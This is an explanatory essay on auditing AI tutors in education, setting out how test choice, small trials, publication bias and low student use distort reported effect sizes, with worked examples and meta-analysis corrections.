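Several small trials of AI tutors found gains of 0.2 to 0.3 SD, while the Khanmigo trial in 18 Tennessee schools found less than 0.1 SD. Education researchers have seen the same pattern in older programmes, where a method produces large gains in an early study, then much smaller ones once thousands of students use it and an outsider sets the test. An auditor needs to know why the gains shrink, to judge how much of a developer's claim to believe and to avoid the same errors when measuring harm.

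### Tests that fit the programme too well

Suppose a reading programme teaches 40 unusual words and the researchers then test students on those words. The control group hasn't been taught them, so students in the programme will almost certainly score higher, whether or not their reading has improved. Slavin and Madden (2011), summarised in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), call such tests treatment-inherent. In the reading and mathematics reviews they examined, these tests always produced much larger effects than tests of material that both groups had covered.

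Wolf and Harbatkin (2023), in *Making Sense of Effect Sizes*, studied the same problem using the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's collection of reviewed studies. According to EdCentral, their sample contained 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes. They counted a test as independent if nobody with a stake in the programme had written it. Independent tests were either broad, covering a whole subject, or narrow, covering one part of it. Tests written by the programme's developer or the study's own researchers produced larger effects than independent tests did. Neither the quality of the studies nor how well schools carried out the programmes explained the difference. The independent and non-independent tests seemed to measure largely different things.

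Estimates of the gap vary a lot. Comparing tests within the same study, Wolf and Harbatkin found effects 0.24 to 0.32 SD larger on tests that were not independent. A HuffPost commentary reports an average effect of 0.52 SD on tests made by researchers or developers and 0.19 SD on independent ones, with gaps of nearly 0.5 SD within the same studies. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) gives the lowest estimate, 0.14 SD. Even that is about twice the gain from Khanmigo, so the choice of test could change the measured effect more than the tutor does.

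Gilbert and Soland looked for the cause of the gap in students' answers to individual questions, using 54 outcomes from 32 trials. Effects varied more from question to question on the researchers' own tests. On one vocabulary test, the average effect was about 0.5 SD, but the effect was more than 3 SD on the word "settle", which the programme had reportedly not taught directly. Allowing for this variation narrowed the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12 SD. In the 2024 version of the paper, which had fewer studies, a similar analysis narrowed it from 0.24 to 0.15 SD. The variation therefore explains less of the gap in the larger dataset, and most of the gap remains unexplained.

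An auditor can still use students' answers to individual questions to check a result. Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*, estimate the effect twice, once by averaging over all the questions and once by giving little weight to questions on which the effect is out of line with the rest. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the result depends on the specific questions asked and may not carry over to another test of the same skill.

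### Studies that developers pay for

Studies that developers carry out or commission also report larger effects than independent studies do. *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of study. According to a summary from the Society for Research on Educational Effectiveness (SREE, 2020), effects for the same programme were 1.7 times as large in the developers' studies, so better programmes can't explain the difference. One likely cause is that developers more often leave disappointing findings unpublished, a form of publication bias.

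Google's trial in Sierra Leone found a gain of 0.26 SD. Dividing by 1.7 gives 0.15 SD, which would still be a useful gain. But 1.7 is an average over many programmes, and the result of any one company's trial may be inflated by far more than that or not at all.

### Small samples and similar students

Cheung and Slavin (2016) compared 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes. Effects were roughly twice as large in small trials as in large ones, and roughly twice as large on tests the experimenters had made as on independent tests. An earlier analysis of 185 mathematics studies by Slavin and Smith (2009) found that a study's size affected its result much more than random assignment did. So if a company announces results from a randomised trial with 60 students, the randomisation is only modest reassurance.

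Small trials can mislead even when nobody hides a result. Researchers running one can visit every classroom and fix every problem the same day, which no school district could afford to do. Straight Talk on Evidence gives the example of Project CRISS, a literacy programme. A very small 18-week trial, using tests the researchers had designed, found a large effect on reading. A far bigger trial then followed students for a full school year with an independent test and found no significant benefit.

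The choice of students can also inflate an effect size without anyone learning more. Suppose a tutor adds 4 marks to every student's score. If scores across a whole year group have an SD of 20 marks, the effect size is 0.2. In a remedial class, where scores lie closer together, the SD might be 10 marks and the effect size would be 0.4. A loss of 4 marks would also look twice as large in the remedial class.

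*The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026) examines studies in poorer countries that measured how many words children could read correctly in a minute. One extra word a minute equalled 0.03 SD in one South African study and 0.55 SD in a Ugandan one. A programme in Yemen ranked 5th of 85 results by effect size, but its gain of 2.5 words a minute ranked 58th. Only 23% of the papers in the main sample reported results in both SDs and ordinary units, so readers usually can't make this comparison.

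### How the benefit of human tutoring shrank

In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations, or "two sigma", above students in ordinary classes. That would put the average tutored student ahead of 98% of those students. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale*, note that Mark Zuckerberg and Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, have both cited the figure.

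The two sigma claim, which the policy researcher Paul von Hippel criticised in 2024, came from small experiments by Bloom's doctoral students. The experiments lasted about three weeks and taught short units on probability or map-making, and the tests covered only those units. Tutored children also took extra tests, got feedback and correction, and had to reach a high standard before moving on. The two sigma effect therefore came from all of this help combined, on a narrow topic, and is no reason to expect the same effect from a tutor over a year of mathematics.

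Kraft and colleagues pooled 265 randomised trials of human tutoring and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. That is already a fifth of Bloom's figure, but 59% of the studies were of programmes with fewer than 100 students. The average fell steadily with size:

| Students offered tutoring | Average effect, all trials |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 SD |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 SD |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 SD |
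| 1,000 or more | 0.14 SD |

Kraft and colleagues then kept only American programmes that used standardised tests. The average effect was 0.21 SD for programmes with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. The second figure is very uncertain, because only nine of the 265 studies covered programmes that large. Effects also vary so widely across the whole sample that Kraft and colleagues would expect a new programme's effect to fall anywhere from a loss of 0.31 SD to a gain of 1.16 SD.

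Most governments that expanded tutoring after the pandemic raised test scores by less than 0.16 SD. In eight American districts, the estimated gains from tutoring and small-group teaching for more than 12,000 students were about 0.03 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in reading, and both could be due to chance. Britain's National Tutoring Programme produced gains of 0.06 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in English among primary pupils and none among older pupils. These studies did not assign students at random, so their estimates may be somewhat off, but the estimates are similar.

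Part of the decline is real. Large programmes were less likely to offer one-to-one tutoring, and the largest gave about 27 hours of tutoring, against 39 hours in programmes with 100 to 399 students. Such differences between studies and programmes account for about 30% of the decline. Small programmes may also have picked the students who stood to gain most, and Kraft and colleagues cite evidence that schools carry out tutoring less well as it expands. A school with fewer than 100 tutored students may truly have gained 0.55 SD, and that figure is misleading only when used to predict the gain for a whole city.

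An AI tutor avoids one of these problems because the thousandth student gets the same model as the first, so its effect may shrink less at scale. But the thousandth student may not get as much attention from a teacher or need the help as much, and the gain in Tennessee was closer to the results of large programmes with human tutors than to those of small AI trials.

### Why significant results from weak studies are exaggerated

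Even an unbiased trial produces misleading results if people pay attention only when it finds something. Suppose a tutor's true effect is a gain of 0.05 SD, and a trial measures it with a standard error of 0.10 SD, which takes about 200 students in each group. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero:

smallest significant result = 1.96 × 0.10 = 0.196 SD

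exaggeration = 0.196 / 0.05 ≈ 3.9

So any significant result from this trial is at least 3.9 times the size of the true effect. If 1,000 teams ran the same trial, about 920 would find nothing significant. About 72 would report a significant gain, and about 7 would report a significant loss, even though the tutor helps. The average size of the significant results would be 0.24 SD, nearly five times the true effect.

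The average of all 1,000 results would be correct. The exaggeration comes entirely from selecting the significant ones, as journals, newspapers and marketing departments tend to do. An auditor who plans one analysis and publishes it whatever the result avoids this bias, though a single result may still be far from the truth by chance.

Better funding doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Experimental education research*, Sims, Anders and colleagues looked at trials for two of the main public funders, in England and the United States. An average trial for the English funder costs around £500,000. Across both funders' trials, the typical 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, was 0.24 SD wide. An estimated effect must therefore reach about 0.12 SD to be distinguishable from zero, but the average effect on broad tests, weighted towards more precise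 trials, is only 0.04 SD.

### What counts as a large effect

Many researchers still use the psychologist Jacob Cohen's benchmarks, which call 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen offered them because nothing better was available. They come from small experiments in social psychology and make almost every school programme look weak.

Kraft (2020) proposed benchmarks based on the effects of education programmes on standardised test scores in well-designed causal studies. An effect below 0.05 SD is small, one from 0.05 to below 0.20 is medium, and one of 0.20 or more is large. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, adds that 36% of effects from randomised trials with such tests are below 0.05 SD. By this standard the Khanmigo gain is respectable. The 0.70 SD that Deng and colleagues reported for ChatGPT is three and a half times the threshold for a large effect.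 That was a reason to doubt it even before anyone checked how the underlying studies had measured learning.

These benchmarks rank programmes meant to help, so they aren't a natural guide to how much harm is too much. A known loss is easier to understand as a comparison. Kraft and colleagues cite estimates that American students' scores fell by 0.24 SD in mathematics and 0.13 SD in reading during the pandemic. Few parents would call it a small harm if a tutor lowered its users' mathematics scores by 0.1 SD, which is about 40% of the fall during the pandemic.

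### How the same errors distort evidence of harm

If the tutor's true effect in the example of 1,000 trials were a loss of 0.05 SD instead of a gain, about 920 teams would find nothing significant, and many readers would take that to mean the tutor is safe. Another 72 would report a loss at least 3.9 times its true size, and 7 would report that the tutor works.

The loss of 0.19 SD among users of the plain chatbot in Turkey may be exaggerated in this way. Its standard error was about 0.08, so a loss had to reach about 0.16 SD to be significant. If the true loss was 0.1 SD, the trial would have detected it only about a quarter of the time, and any significant estimate would have overstated it by at least half. Bastani and colleagues might have published whatever they found, but the trial became famous because it found a loss, so the 17% figure is still subject to selection. A repeat of the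 trial would probably find a smaller loss.

A test that fits the tutor closely can also conceal a loss elsewhere. Imagine a mathematics exam in which a third of the questions cover topics that students practised with the tutor. Its users average 6 percentage points more than the control group on those questions and 3 points less on the rest, because the practice took time from other topics. A developer who tests only the practised topics will report a gain of 6 points. The full exam will show no change at all:

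6 × 1/3 − 3 × 2/3 = 0

Neither result reveals the loss. The auditor has to report the two parts of the exam separately.

### When a narrow test is the right one

Sims and colleagues think education researchers have become too attached to broad tests. They report that the typical effect in Wolf and Harbatkin's data was 0.10 SD on broad tests and 0.17 SD on narrow ones, so a trial with a broad test would need nearly three times as many students to detect the typical effect. Since most trials are too imprecise to rank programmes anyway, Sims and colleagues would rather use a test that can show whether a method works at all.

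In an experiment by Rohrer and colleagues, 54 mathematics classes practised either one type of problem at a time or several types mixed together. On a surprise test a month later, the classes with mixed practice scored 0.83 SD higher. The test covered exactly the content of the worksheets, so this result isn't comparable with the effect of tutoring on a state exam, but it is still good evidence that mixing problems helps.

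By contrast, *Making Common Measures More Common*, from the US Institute of Education Sciences (IES), warns that tests made for a single study inflate claims and prevent comparisons, and it promises more support for shared tests. A school choosing between two tutors needs a shared test. But an auditor looking for harm first needs to know whether there is a loss, and a broad exam can easily miss a loss that affects only a few topics.

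The Turkish exam was very narrow but fair to both groups, because all the students had practised the same problems. Four sessions with a chatbot would probably have had no visible effect on national exam scores. A narrow test becomes misleading when only one group has met the material, when its author has a stake in the result, or when someone treats its effect size as a measure of general ability. An independent author can write a narrow test that avoids these problems.

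### Rules for an auditor

No one yet applies a standard set of corrections to claims about AI tutors. The evidence from older programmes supports these rules:

- Judge the size of a benefit only on tests that neither the developer nor the study's authors wrote. What Works Clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2023) offers a model, since it has reviewers assess whether tests are independent and does not accept quiz or exam scores from within a course. Scores on a tutor's own quizzes should not count either.
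- Report a narrow test of what students practised and a broad test of the subject side by side, and never average them into one effect size.
- Give every result in marks as well as SDs, and take the SD from a wide group, such as all students of that age in the region. Otherwise a tutor for struggling students will look more powerful, or more harmful, than it is.
- Compare a tutor with programmes of similar size that used a similar kind of test. For a tutor in a large American district, 0.16 SD is a more sensible comparison than 0.42, and two sigma is no use at all.
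- Don't multiply the corrections together. Small trials often use their own tests and often come from developers, so halving an effect for its sample, halving it again for its test and dividing by 1.7 for its sponsor would count some of the same inflation several times.
- Treat a result that isn't significant as reassuring only if its confidence interval excludes the harm threshold. If the threshold is a loss of 0.1 SD, an estimate of zero with a standard error of 0.10 leaves the question open.

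An auditor can also pull a surprising result towards what similar programmes usually achieve, with a stronger pull on less precise results:

adjusted effect = w × reported effect + (1 − w) × usual effect

w = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

Here the spread is the SD of true effects among similar programmes. Suppose the usual effect is 0.04 SD, the spread is 0.10 SD, and a small trial reports a gain of 0.30 SD with a standard error of 0.10. Then w is 0.5 and the adjusted effect is 0.17 SD. If a large trial had reported the same gain with a standard error of 0.03, w would be about 0.92 and the adjusted effect 0.28 SD.

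The usual effect of 0.04 SD comes from broad tests, so it doesn't suit a narrow one. How much effects vary among AI tutors is also still a guess. The formula shrinks reported losses too, which makes it easy for a developer to explain away a harm. An auditor should use the formula to estimate how large a loss is likely to be, but should still run a larger test whenever the unadjusted loss crosses the harm threshold.

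## How unpublished results distort the evidence on AI tutors

An auditor has to know what similar tutors usually achieve to decide how far to adjust a surprising result towards the usual one. That figure normally comes from a meta-analysis, which can include only the results that researchers can find. If researchers, journals and companies leave disappointing results unpublished, the average comes out too high even when every published study is sound. Published averages for AI and learning reach 0.87 SD. Corrections for missing studies shrink some of these averages to almost nothing and barely change others, so an auditor needs to know how the corrections work before relying on one.

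### How selection shifts an average

Take again the 1,000 invented trials of a tutor whose true effect is a gain of 0.05 SD. The 72 or so significant gains average 0.24 SD, and the other 928 results average 0.035 SD. Suppose journals publish all 72 significant gains but only a tenth of the rest:

published average = (72 × 0.24 + 93 × 0.035) / 165 ≈ 0.12 SD

That is more than twice the true effect. With 165 trials, the standard error would be only about 0.01, so the wrong estimate would also look very precise.

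Someone who knew that nine tenths of the other trials were missing could count each of the 93 ten times, which brings the average back to 0.05. A selection model makes much the same correction, except that the analyst has to estimate how many trials are missing. The estimate uses each trial's z-value, which is its effect divided by its standard error. If nobody selects results, about as many z-values should fall just below 1.96, the threshold for significance, as just above it. A sudden drop below the threshold suggests that results are missing, and the analyst can estimate how many from the size of the drop.

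Funnel plots rely on the size of the studies instead. Researchers plot each study's effect against its standard error. Large studies should cluster near the average and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides, so the points form a funnel. If small studies with poor results are missing, one corner of the funnel is empty, and a calculation called Egger's test checks for the imbalance. A related correction, the precision-effect test (PET), fits a line through the points:

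effect = a + b × standard error

The corrected average is a, the effect expected in a study so large that its standard error is zero.

Neither method would help with the 1,000 invented trials, because the trials all have the same standard error. A funnel plot can also be lopsided without publication bias, since small tutoring programmes may really work better than large ones.

Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), in *Z-Curve Plot*, compared the methods on 300 simulated studies with a true average effect of 0.30 SD. They removed about half of the studies that were negative or not significant, 118 in all, which raised the average from 0.301 to 0.358. Egger's test did not detect the bias. A selection model detected the drop in studies at the significance threshold and lowered the average to 0.308. PET estimated 0.317, but a comparison of model fit wrongly favoured the model without publication bias.

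Since nobody knows beforehand which method suits a real set of studies, some researchers use robust Bayesian meta-analysis. They fit many models, some of which assume that the tutor has no effect or that no results are missing, and give more weight to those that predict the data better. *Meta-Analysis with JASP, Part II* (2025) describes the standard version, which combines six patterns of selection with PET and a variant of it. In the simulation, averaging the models this way gave 0.309.

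### 1,840 results, corrected

Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, applied model averaging to 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. They found strong evidence of severe publication bias. The corrected average effect was 0.196 SD, about a third of the uncorrected average. Given the models, there is a 95% probability that the true average lies between 0.000 and 0.323 SD (the 95% credible interval). The lower limit is exactly zero because some of the models assume no effect.

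A school choosing one tutor needs the prediction interval, which shows where the effect in a single new study would probably fall. It runs from a loss of 1.521 SD to a gain of 1.908 SD. If effects follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, this interval implies that about 40% of new effects would be negative and more than a third would be losses greater than 0.1 SD, so knowing that the average is positive would hardly help the school. Bartoš and colleagues also looked for kinds of study in which AI brought consistent benefits and found none.

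Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the studies' tests, comparison groups and the software they call AI, so it doesn't follow that four in ten tutors harm students. Some of the studies date from before 2023, when few students could have used a chatbot like ChatGPT. A loss of 1.5 SD would leave the average user behind about 94% of students who didn't use the tutor, and none of the trials described earlier found a loss close to that size. The range that Kraft and colleagues calculated for human tutoring was less than half as wide.

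The spread also means that a school with even one decent trial of its own tutor can practically ignore the average for AI as a whole. An interval this wide corresponds to a standard deviation of true effects of about 0.87. With that value, the formula for adjusting a reported effect gives a trial with a standard error of 0.10 a weight of 0.99 and the general average a weight of 0.01.

### The retracted ChatGPT meta-analysis

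The best-known of the large averages came from a meta-analysis of 51 studies by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University, published in May 2025 in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. They reported that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.867 standard deviations and recommended its broad use across grade levels. Readers opened the paper online almost 400,000 times within a month, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026).

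A reanalysis of the same data appeared within six days but attracted far less attention. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* (Bartoš, Martinková and Wagenmakers, 2025) concluded that, after correction for publication bias, the effects shrank greatly and the evidence for a benefit disappeared. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of AI in mathematics, put the corrected effect at 0.37 SD. That is still sizeable, but a correction can leave an estimate too uncertain to count as evidence of any effect.

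Other critics questioned the data. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* alleged numerous mistakes in copying results from the original studies. Lawson and colleagues found that, of the 51 articles, one duplicated another, one had itself been retracted, one had no control group and one was a meta-analysis. In two more, the students never used ChatGPT and only studied material prepared with it.

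The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, almost a year after publishing it. By then other researchers had cited it hundreds of times, according to Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. The editor cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" without giving details, and Wang and Fan did not reply to the journal's messages. The retraction therefore does not show which fault was decisive, and it is not evidence that ChatGPT fails to help.

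### Unequal comparison groups

Publishing every missing study would not have made the average reliable, because many of the studies compared groups that differed in more than their use of ChatGPT. Lawson and colleagues examined 46 of Wang and Fan's comparisons and could confirm that both groups were taught by similar methods in only four. The methods differed in 17, and 16 of those differences favoured the ChatGPT group. Typically, students with ChatGPT had help with their problems while the control group had none. In eight comparisons, students could still use ChatGPT during the final test.

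Only three of the 46 comparisons clearly matched the groups on teaching methods, practice for the test and study time. If the unreported details all showed matching groups, the total would rise to 29, so much of the doubt comes from poor reporting. Of the 18 comparisons that found a significant gain on a direct test of learning, two clearly matched the groups.

Correcting for publication bias does not correct for unfair comparisons. A selection model estimates what the average effect would have been if researchers had published everything. If most studies gave the AI group extra help, that average still includes the effect of the help. An auditor should exclude unfair comparisons first, then correct for missing results.

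### Meta-analyses with little sign of bias

Some literatures on AI and learning look less distorted. The sixth version of *LLAMA LIMA*, from November 2026, covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants. The average gain in mathematics is 0.52 SD, and correcting for publication bias only reduces it to 0.50, with a credible interval from 0.00 to 0.72. Assuming a 50% probability of bias before the analysis, the data lower it to 27%, which is weak evidence against bias.

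Strohmaier and colleagues screened studies unusually carefully, writing to the researchers when data looked implausible and excluding the study if nobody answered. But they didn't look for theses or unpublished reports, so they could detect missing results only statistically. Only three of the 37 studies had a delayed test. The average gain was 0.68 SD when students had AI in addition to a teacher, 0.21 SD when neither group had a teacher, and 0.09 SD when AI replaced the teacher. These averages come from different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain the gaps, but homework with a chatbot is closer to the condition without a teacher than to the one with both AI and a teacher.

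In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 effects on programming exam results from ten studies. They found an average gain of 0.14 SD (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.47) and no sign of publication bias. The average effect was a gain of 0.76 SD when students could use AI in the exam and a loss of 0.06 SD when they could not. The interval for exams without AI, −0.36 to 0.24, includes both a useful gain and a loss of 0.1 SD.

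Across science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as a whole, correcting for publication bias makes a large difference. In an early version of *Evidence of Impact and Interpretational Limits of Generative AI in STEM education*, Boolzen and colleagues reported an average effect of 0.739 SD from 33 studies. The funnel plot was lopsided, but a fail-safe test suggested that the result was robust. Such a test typically estimates how many unpublished null results would make the average no longer significant. That number can be high even when the average is several times too large. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a corrected estimate of 0.076 SD from the published version. The two versions may not include exactly the same studies, so the correction may not explain the whole drop.

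| Meta-analysis | Subject | Average before correction | Average after correction | Evidence of publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Fan (retracted) | ChatGPT, all subjects | 0.87 SD | 0.37 SD | Substantial |
| Boolzen and colleagues | STEM | 0.74 SD | 0.08 SD | Substantial |
| Bartoš and colleagues | AI of all kinds | About 0.6 SD | 0.20 SD | Severe |
| Strohmaier and colleagues | Mathematics | 0.52 SD | 0.50 SD | Weak evidence against |
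| Maier and colleagues | Programming exams | 0.14 SD | 0.14 SD | None found |

### Why the corrections disagree

The meta-analyses disagree partly because they cover different studies. Research on mathematics may suffer less from missing results than research on AI in general, and strict screening may have removed some of the worst studies. With only 11 effects, even a large gap in a funnel plot can be indistinguishable from chance, so finding no sign of missing results for programming exams is only weak evidence that none are missing.

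The methods can also disagree about the same studies, because each detects only certain kinds of selection. Bartoš and Schimmack describe a meta-analysis of 37 trials in which people learned how their behaviour compared with that of others. The average effect was 0.17 SD, Egger's test found no problem, and the original researchers thought publication bias unlikely. But there were far too few negative results, and researchers seemed to have selected results for being positive, whether or not they were significant. Neither PET nor a simple selection model accounts for that kind of selection. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis does, and it reduced the average to −0.008 SD. *LLAMA LIMA* also covers 37 studies and passed this broader check, which makes its result more credible than if it had passed Egger's test alone.

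Real differences between studies can also look like publication bias. Maier and colleagues found a strongly lopsided funnel plot in their analysis of programmers' productivity, but the trim-and-fill method, which fills gaps in the plot with hypothetical studies, added none. AI raised productivity by 0.73 SD in laboratory experiments and by 0.01 SD in open-source projects, so the type of study may explain the plot's shape better than missing results do.

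Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which averages across models, still tends to overestimate effects where p-hacking is common, according to *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024). P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting whichever comes out significant.

An auditor who needs a usual effect should therefore try several values. The small trial in the earlier example had a reported gain of 0.30 SD and a weight of 0.5. Its adjusted gain is 0.19 SD if the usual effect is 0.08 SD, 0.25 SD if it is 0.20 SD, and 0.40 SD if it is 0.50 SD. If the school's decision would change between these adjusted gains, the school needs a larger trial.

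### Results that companies keep

All of these corrections use published results to estimate what is missing, so they are no use for results that companies keep unpublished. A company can randomly assign students to two versions of a tutor and compare the results within days. Software companies do this routinely, but outsiders don't know how many of these comparisons the makers of AI tutors have run, or what they found.

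Selective release can make changes that do nothing look effective. Suppose a company tests 20 changes to its tutor, none of which makes any difference, with 800 students in each group. The standard error of each comparison is 0.05 SD. On average, the best of the 20 results will be a gain of about 0.09 SD, slightly more than the gain in the Khanmigo trial, and there is a 40% chance that at least one gain will be statistically significant. If the company publishes only the best result, outsiders can't tell whether it was the only trial, and a funnel plot can't reveal the missing results because it would have just one point.

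Unpublished results matter even more to an auditor looking for harm. A company might find that students who get answers faster use the tutor more but do worse on a later test without it. It would have a commercial reason to keep the faster version and no obvious reason to publish the test results. Most internal comparisons probably don't include such a test, because the company already records clicks, minutes and practice scores but would have to arrange an unaided test with a school.

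Some companies do publish trials. Google has reported on its tutors in Sierra Leone and Britain, and OpenAI has developed measures of how ChatGPT's Study Mode affects learning. Code Acts in Education warns that technology companies may become the main trusted source of evidence because so much academic work has been poor. Company trials can be larger and better designed than the studies that Wang and Fan pooled. But readers need to know how many other trials a company ran to judge how much weight to give one good result.

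A company could reasonably object to publishing every comparison, since many test minor details such as the colour of a button and others would reveal its release plans to competitors. A workable rule would cover only comparisons that measure what students can do alone or what they believe, and those that test a change in how readily the tutor gives answers. A short delay before publication would keep most release plans private. The law would determine whether anyone could force a company to follow this rule.

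### Registering audits and publishing every result

The usual remedy is registration, in which researchers publish a dated plan naming the main outcome and the analysis before they have any data. Medicine offers some evidence that this works. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large, publicly funded American trials on preventing or treating heart disease. A significant benefit on the main outcome was found in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only two of the 25 published later, after researchers had to declare that outcome in advance. Other things changed over the same years, including the care that control groups received, so registration may not explain the whole fall.

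Nobody yet keeps a register of AI tutor audits. An entry would need to name the version of the tutor, the students, the comparison group, the unaided test, the harm threshold and the deadline for publishing results. Without a deadline, an auditor could register a plan and then quietly abandon it.

If a register lists only the audits people choose to start, a company could still test its tutor privately and register an audit only if the test went well. A better register would start with a list of the tutors students use and record the audits of each one. A school could then see from an empty entry that nobody has reported on that tutor.

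Publishing null results is useful even when each audit is too small to be conclusive on its own. Suppose a tutor causes a loss of 0.08 SD and 16 districts each run an audit with a standard error of 0.10. Each audit has about a 12% chance of finding a significant loss, so around 14 of the 16 would report no clear effect. Pooling all 16 gives a standard error of 0.025, which puts the loss more than three standard errors from zero. If the true effect also varied between districts with an SD of 0.10, the pooled standard error would be 0.035, and the loss would still be just over two standard errors from zero. If most of the districts decided that a null result wasn't worth publishing, nobody would discover the loss.

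*LLAMA LIMA* is a good model for pooling study results. Strohmaier and colleagues repeat their search every two months, publish a new version and list what has changed. In the November version, they removed one study because they had misclassified its control group and another because it used a different team's data without acknowledgment. The average effect fell from 0.57 to 0.52 SD. Wang and Fan's figure, by contrast, stayed unchanged until the journal withdrew the paper.

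Frequent updates create a risk of false alarms. An auditor who tests a harmless tutor after each of five equal batches of data, using the usual 5% standard each time, has about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference at least once. The plan should therefore set a stricter standard for each check. It should also specify which audits to combine. Patrick O'Neill, who examined 14 meta-analyses of AI in education and found serious faults in all of them, objects to treating "AI" or "ChatGPT" as a single intervention. A pooled estimate for one tutor, with its versions identified and the prediction interval reported beside the average, would avoid that mistake and give schools a usable figure.

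## Whether students use the tutor as intended

Auditors can't interpret their results without knowing how students used the tutor. A finding of no effect could mean that the tutor is harmless or that hardly anyone opened it. A harmful effect could come from the tutor working as designed or from students using it to copy answers. Implementation fidelity is how closely actual use matches the use that the developer designed or tested. In several recent trials of AI tutors, fidelity was so low that researchers now disagree about what the trials tested.

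### The parts of implementation fidelity

Researchers who evaluate school programmes usually divide fidelity into five parts. To measure these in older programmes, they had to observe classes or rely on teachers' reports. An AI tutor's logs can be used to measure most of them automatically, but they provide the least information about the control group.

| Part | Question for an AI tutor | What to take from the logs | What the logs miss |
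|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | How much does each student use it? | Weeks with any use, active minutes, problems attempted | Whether the student is paying attention |
| Adherence | Is it running in the intended mode? | The settings and instructions in force for each message | What teachers tell students to do with it |
| Quality | Are its replies accurate and suitably helpful? | A random sample of conversations for teachers to mark | Whether the student understood the reply |
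| Student response | What do students do with the help? | Attempts before asking, next step after a hint | Work on paper |
| Difference from the control group | How much more AI help does the tutor group get? | Control students' use of the same tutor | Use of every other chatbot |

Averages are a poor way to report how much students use the tutor. If one student in ten uses it for an hour a week and the other nine never open it, the average is six minutes, which describes none of them. A single fidelity score would be worse still, because combining amount of use with response could hide the students an auditor most needs to find. A student who uses the tutor every day to copy answers would score highly on amount and badly on response.

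A general chatbot such as ChatGPT has no intended use as a tutor. Before checking whether students use one as intended, the auditor and the school would have to write down what good use looks like, for example that students attempt a problem before asking about it.

### How little students use educational software

As a rule of thumb, only about 5% of students use a piece of educational software as directed, which education researchers call the five-percent problem (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Laurence Holt, who published an essay on the problem in 2024, argued that such software tends to help students who are already strong and motivated (*11th Grader Takes An AI Tutoring Deep Dive*, Education Next). A company that reports results only for students who used its product as directed is therefore mostly reporting on students who were already strong and motivated.

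AI has not solved the problem of low use. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 primary school pupils. Every pupil had access to the tutor, and some also had a helper beside them who gave encouragement and fixed technical problems. The schools were supposed to provide at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Among pupils without a helper, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the tutor. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second. The company that makes the tutor says benefits typically begin at 30 minutes a week.

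The helpers increased the number of stories pupils read by 71% in the first district and 80% in the second. In the first district, though, that was only one extra story every five weeks, and reading scores didn't improve in either district. These trials can't show whether the AI tutor teaches reading, because both groups had it. They also couldn't have revealed much harm, because pupils used the tutor in only four or five weeks, on average, and the trials lasted 14 to 31 weeks.

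Goblins, a mathematics practice website with an AI tutor, did better. Deer Valley, a school district in Arizona, introduced it to 6,000 middle school students in 2025–26. Teachers assigned the problems, and the tutor helped through text, drawings on a shared whiteboard or speech from a cartoon avatar of the teacher. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. As Barshay points out, the more frequent users may just have been more interested in mathematics. Teachers also decided who got the problems, and some didn't use the tool, so the comparison partly reflects differences between teachers.

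Whether Goblins avoided the five-percent problem depends on how use is defined. Half of the students solved two problems a week, but only 6% used the site for half an hour a week, which is a more common recommendation for educational software. An auditor should therefore define use before seeing any results. Otherwise, a developer could choose the cut-off that gives the best combination of take-up and scores.

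Students who rarely use their school's tutor may still use other AI. Sal Khan told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo had been a "non-event" for most students, yet nearly half of 15-year-olds in OECD countries use chatbots every week to learn.

### From the offer to the user

A randomised trial most reliably measures the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered the tutor, whether or not the student used it. This is what a school needs to know before buying one. A parent whose child uses the tutor every night needs the effect on users, and comparing users with non-users would bring back all the differences in motivation that randomisation removed. Researchers divide instead:

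effect per user = intention-to-treat effect / take-up

Suppose 40% of students offered a tutor use it, and the offer lowers the whole group's average score by 0.04 SD. If the offer made no difference to the other 60%, the users' scores fell by an average of 0.1 SD (0.04 / 0.4). This calculation is valid only if the offer affects students solely through their use of the tutor and the control group doesn't have the tutor.

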